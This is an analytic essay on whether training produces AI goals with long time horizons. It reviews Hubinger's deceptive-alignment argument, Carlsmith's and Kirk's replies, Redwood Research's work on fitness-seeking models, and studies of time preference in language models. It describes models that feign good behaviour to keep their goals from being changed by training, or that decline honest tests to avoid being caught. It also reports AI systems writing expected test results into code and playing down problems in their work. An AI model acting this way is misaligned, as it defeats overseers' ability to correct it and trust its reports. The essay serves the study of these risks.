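Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a trained model into a world model, an objective, and an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve the objective. He assumes that the training tasks are hard enough that every successful model needs much the same world model and optimisation procedure. If so, models that score equally well differ in description length only because their objectives differ in length.

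| The model's objective | What the objective must specify | Why the model scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| the training objective itself | all of the training objective | it pursues that objective directly |
| whatever the training objective turns out to be | a pointer to the right part of the world model | it looks up the objective and pursues it |
| any long-term goal, such as gold coins for ever | only that goal | good behaviour now helps it to get coins later |

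Hubinger calls the last kind of model "deceptively aligned" and expects it to have the simplest objective. As the training objective becomes more complicated, the other two objectives get longer, but "gold coins for ever" stays the same length.

In this argument, the long-term goal is simpler because it can have any target, whereas the other objectives have to match what the developers reward. That doesn't show that a long horizon takes fewer bits to specify than a short one. If the developers reward collecting gold coins within the episode, the targets are equally simple, and any difference in simplicity has to come from the clause about time. Carlsmith points out that a training objective could well be this simple.

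Hubinger also describes how training might produce such a model. Early on, the model learns proxies, rough stand-ins for the training objective, such as heading for anything that looks like a coin. Later it learns enough about its training that its knowledge of what the developers want is more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent could close this gap by building a pointer to the developers' objective, but Hubinger expects that to take many corrections. He compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, a simple rule that gives the wrong answer if a human hatched the egg.

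The alternative is to make the proxies long-term, which Hubinger calls "a really short and simple modification." A model that wants coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so that training doesn't change its goal, and it can immediately use everything it knows about what the developers want.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk doubts that it is so simple, because the world model and the planner must be able to handle the long term before a long-term goal can have any effect. A planner that has only ever searched ten moves ahead won't start planning decades ahead just because its goal now extends that far. Proxies may also depend on time. For example, "start wrapping up this attempt" is useful only near the end of a task, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be without a time limit. Kirk considers this second point sketchier than the first.

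Kirk also objects to the comparison of goal lengths. A deceptive model plans to score well in training, so it has to know the full training objective and be able to refer to it. If its world model already contains a single pointer to that objective, another model could use the same pointer as its goal. That goal might be about as short as "gold coins for ever", which would remove most of the advantage in Hubinger's table. The objection about planning is weaker for models that developers train to run long projects, because those models need long-range planning whatever their goals are.

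### How much a few bits could matter

Hubinger doesn't estimate how large the difference in simplicity is. He says a gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while a gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. When a commenter asked about applying two or four times as much pressure against deception, he replied that this amounts to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small.

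Carlsmith's estimate is much smaller relative to the size of a network. As described earlier, he reckons that choosing among 2^50 concepts takes at most about 50 extra parameters out of a trillion. The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- The model's labels for its concepts are, on average, about as short as they could be.
- The simplest goal that scores well without scheming has a label of roughly average length.
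- Each bit of a label takes one parameter.
- The model stores its goal as a label that points to a concept.

By the same accounting, roughly specifying a time horizon takes about six parameters. Whether that is negligible depends on why training favours simple solutions.

The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a compact algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, which raises the score. Freeing six parameters out of a trillion could hardly raise the score noticeably, so on this account the length of a time clause makes almost no difference.

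But training may also favour simple functions apart from how well they score. A network with random parameters may be much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Carlsmith cites evidence for this from small networks that map a string of binary inputs to a single output. Hubinger cites experiments in which gradient descent reached particular solutions about as often as they appeared among random networks that performed well. If training works like this, a six-bit difference in simplicity could conceivably make the simpler objective 64 times as likely.

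That argument has large gaps. The experiments measure the simplicity of everything a network computes, and its goal is only one part of that. Under the Levin bound, the theoretical result behind the experiments, the probability of a function f is at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where the constant c depends on the network's design. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that a function six bits shorter is 64 times as likely. Carlsmith adds that a preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple, but that there is no "true goal" the same preference would help it find.

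A preference for simplicity strong enough for six bits to matter would also have odd consequences. In Carlsmith's toy list of numbered concepts, a goal among the first 100 takes at most 7 bits to specify, while "reward on the episode" takes about 15. The choice of target would therefore affect the odds more than the choice of horizon. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a network trained entirely on gold coins to learn that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this. Perhaps concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would make "reward on the episode" easier to learn as well.

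### When training can tell two horizons apart

A small difference in simplicity can matter most when training doesn't otherwise favor one goal over another. Carlsmith describes a model that wants gold coins over all time but doesn't know that other episodes exist. It collects coins exactly as a model with a within-episode goal would, so training creates no pressure to change its goal.

This stops being true once the model can give up coins in this episode for more coins later. Suppose training works like Bayesian updating, which is a generous assumption for the simplicity argument. Suppose also that in one such test, a model with the unlimited goal chooses the later coins 99% of the time, and one with the within-episode goal does so 1% of the time. If training rewards taking the coins now, a single test shifts the odds by a factor of 99 in favour of the within-episode goal. That is 6.6 bits,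 enough to outweigh a six-bit advantage in length.

Carlsmith suggests that developers deliberately run tests like this before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand may take the coins now to protect its goal, and the test then can't distinguish between the two horizons. Even without deliberate tests, a model that spends effort on consequences beyond the episode will often score slightly worse than one that doesn't. He is unsure whether either kind of pressure would remove all goals that extend beyond the episode in practice.

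### Getting from a short horizon to a long one

So far we have compared finished models, but gradient descent also has to reach them. Researchers disagree about how much the path training takes affects the final model, and Hubinger describes evidence on both sides. When researchers trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some behaved very differently on new tasks, which suggests that the path matters a lot. In other experiments, small networks learning arithmetic eventually settled on an exact algorithm whatever they had done earlier. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the path matters little, in which case the simplicity of the final model matters more.

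If the route does matter, a long horizon may be hard to reach even though it is easy to describe. Suppose a model works in episodes of ten steps. It can grab 1 coin now, which training penalises, or behave well and collect 100 coins when training ends in a million steps. If it discounts with an effective horizon of H steps, the later coins are worth about

100 × e^(−1,000,000/H)

The model behaves well for the sake of the later coins only if they are worth more than 1 coin to it, which requires H to be above about 217,000. At H = 10 they are worth about 10^(−43,000) of a coin, and at H = 11 still practically nothing. Lengthening the horizon by one step therefore brings no gain in training. It may lower the score, since the model will sometimes give up reward in this episode for something just after it.

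In the rough code for horizons used earlier, 2^3 steps and 2^18 steps both take about six bits. But a model has to double its horizon fifteen times to get from the first to the second, and only the last doubling changes its choice. The longer horizon also improves the model's score only if the model knows that it is in training and that training would change it if it misbehaved. That knowledge improves the score in this way only if the model has the longer horizon, although the knowledge may be useful to the model for other reasons.

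Carlsmith has similar doubts about whether gradient descent could reach a longer horizon, even if one would be beneficial. Removing the time limit in a single step would avoid the unhelpful steps in between, but it isn't clear that a tiny change to the parameters could do that. In his example, a tiny adjustment to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future seems unlikely to make him devote himself to the far future instead. Such a change would presumably affect what he pays attention to and how he plans, as well as any separate part of his brain that stores his goals.

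Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule it out. People once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements, and a network with a trillion parameters may have routes that nobody would guess. A weak long-term drive might also arise by chance among many others. If it leads to behaviour that scores well, gradient descent can gradually strengthen it, without having to lengthen a short-term goal.

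### Training on longer episodes

Developers increasingly want models that can work on long projects, and may train them on longer episodes. Carlsmith considers episodes that last a month. Training still can't penalise a model for neglecting what happens after the episode ends, such as the fate of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. A model that sacrifices reward during the month for the sake of those galaxies gets a lower score, just as it would with five-minute episodes.

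Carlsmith nevertheless expects longer episodes to make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes learns to consider and predict distant consequences, so it already has much of the machinery that Kirk argues such goals need. Carlsmith also has a hazy intuition that such a model is more likely to have goals with no time limit, though he can't see how to justify it. He considers appealing to simplicity, but doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". Rounded to a power of two in seconds, each again takes about six bits to specify.

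Long episodes are impractical for goals that take years, because each training example would take years too. A developer may instead reward decisions for their predicted effects, as in the earlier example of a company that wants higher profits. The model may then learn the goal of raising profits or the goal of pleasing the judges. If it learns a long-term goal, its horizon depends on how far ahead the judges look rather than on the length of the episode. The judges' predictions are also less precise than real outcomes. A judge might expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people, so training may not distinguish between a goal that includes avoiding that harm and one that doesn't.

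### Goals that aim at doing well in training

More recent work focuses more on models with the goal of succeeding in training for its own sake. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several versions of this goal and contrasts them with scheming, in which a model pursues success in training only as a means to something else.

| What the model wants | How far ahead it cares |
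|---|---|
| a high return on its present action | to the last reward that training credits to that action |
| a high reward on the episode | to the end of the episode |
| influence over what the AI does once deployed | through deployment |
| a long-term goal that success in training will help it reach | decades or more |

Redwood Research regards all the goals in the table as simple in the same way, because each is a single goal that applies in every context. A model could instead have a patchwork of motives, one for each kind of task. A single goal may have an advantage because training reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in more situations. This kind of simplicity doesn't favour any particular horizon, since all the goals share it.

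Unlike the others, a schemer needs a rule to stop pursuing success in training once this no longer serves its real goal. Training never triggers this rule, so the part of the network that contains it might decay. The model would then pursue success in training unconditionally. This is a reason to expect the shorter horizons in the table, but it depends on which parts of a network training keeps in use and has little to do with how long a description the time horizon needs.

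The top two goals can also be impossible to tell apart. The return on an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, so even a model that maximises only the return on its present action takes later rewards into account. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, equal to the reward on the episode, so the two goals lead to identical behaviour. The goals lead to different behaviour if developers add a separate reward for particular actions, as in the MONA experiments, or limit how strongly training can reinforce any one action.

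Developers' own tests can select for models with longer horizons. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed-off setting. A model that wants reward on the current episode should take the offer, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards. A model that wants influence in deployment should decline to avoid being caught. If developers keep training until no model takes the offer, they may remove the models with short horizons and keep those with longer ones. This assumes the models believe the offer, which Redwood Research considers doubtful.

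Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that by 2026 AI systems routinely did things like writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. This behaviour resembles a desire to score well on the task at hand, but it is only weak evidence of a short horizon, because narrower habits or a schemer's need for a high score could also produce it.

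Redwood Research expects many fitness-seeking goals to be short-term in calendar time, since performance in training depended only on fairly immediate consequences. But it doubts they would stay short-term. A model that mostly pursues immediate reward has little reason to preserve that goal in its future self. If it also has a slight long-term goal, it does have a reason to preserve that one, which may gradually take over. Since "reward" has no clear meaning once training stops, as Ngo also argued, the model might also reconsider its goals.

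Copies of a model can also influence each other through shared memory. Suppose a company runs a million copies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of forming a long-term ambition. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, and the ambition could then spread to the others. Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X after that persona had spread between its conversations. So a model might finish training with a short horizon and acquire a longer one while it is in use.

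### Patient behaviour from myopic training

Some older experimental evidence supports the idea that selection can lengthen a horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether setting gamma to 0 produces myopic agents, using a give-or-take problem of the kind described earlier. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step.

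With ordinary policy-gradient training, the agents were myopic as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many agents then learned to cooperate, although gamma was still 0. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacements.

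Part of the explanation is that replacement can reward benefits that arrive after the present step. But agents sometimes cooperated even when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now was probably also cooperating on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit when agents are compared. The same correlation helps explain why the Q-learning agents described earlier cooperated most of the time in three out of five runs.

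In the policy-gradient experiments, each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Patient and impatient agents therefore had the same description length, and neither kind of policy specified a time horizon. The difference in behaviour came entirely from how the researchers selected the agents. We can't infer from such small agents whether description length matters in a large network, but the experiments do show that an objective's formal horizon can differ from the horizon of the behaviour that training produces.

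Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the effect by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. With small populations and very frequent replacement, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy also failed in a simulated news service, where the system had to predict which article a user would click on. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster than ordinary training did.

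### Time preferences in language models

Researchers can offer a language model a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The answers measure how the model trades off rewards over time, which is different from how many bits its goal takes to specify. The rewards are also usually hypothetical, so the answers may reflect text about money in the model's training data more than any goal it has.

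*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent value systems, and includes temporal discounting among the values it analyses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less coherence when models chose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one of roughly $25, $55 or $85. A consistent discounter should be more willing to wait when the later payment is larger, and less willing when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

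Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. It estimates a number k in the hyperbolic formula

present value = reward / (1 + k × days of delay)

A larger k means more impatience. k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models, or three to eight times lower. At these rates, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today to the people and between $39 and $63 to the models. But the models' patience wasn't stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. If a model's gamma changes with the wording of the question, the model may not have a single time horizon to describe.

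The same researchers tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some smaller Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

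Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters there, so the model had a concept of horizon that a goal could point to. Adding a single vector to the activity at one layer could make the model favour long-term or short-term answers. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of 3.4, but at a slightly greater strength the quality of the model's writing began to suffer. This fits Hubinger's idea that a small internal change can lengthen a horizon, though the vector changed the model's answers to questions about time, which needn't involve a lasting goal. The model also mostly failed to act on the deadlines it represented in detail, so a concept can be easy to point to without having much influence on what a model does.
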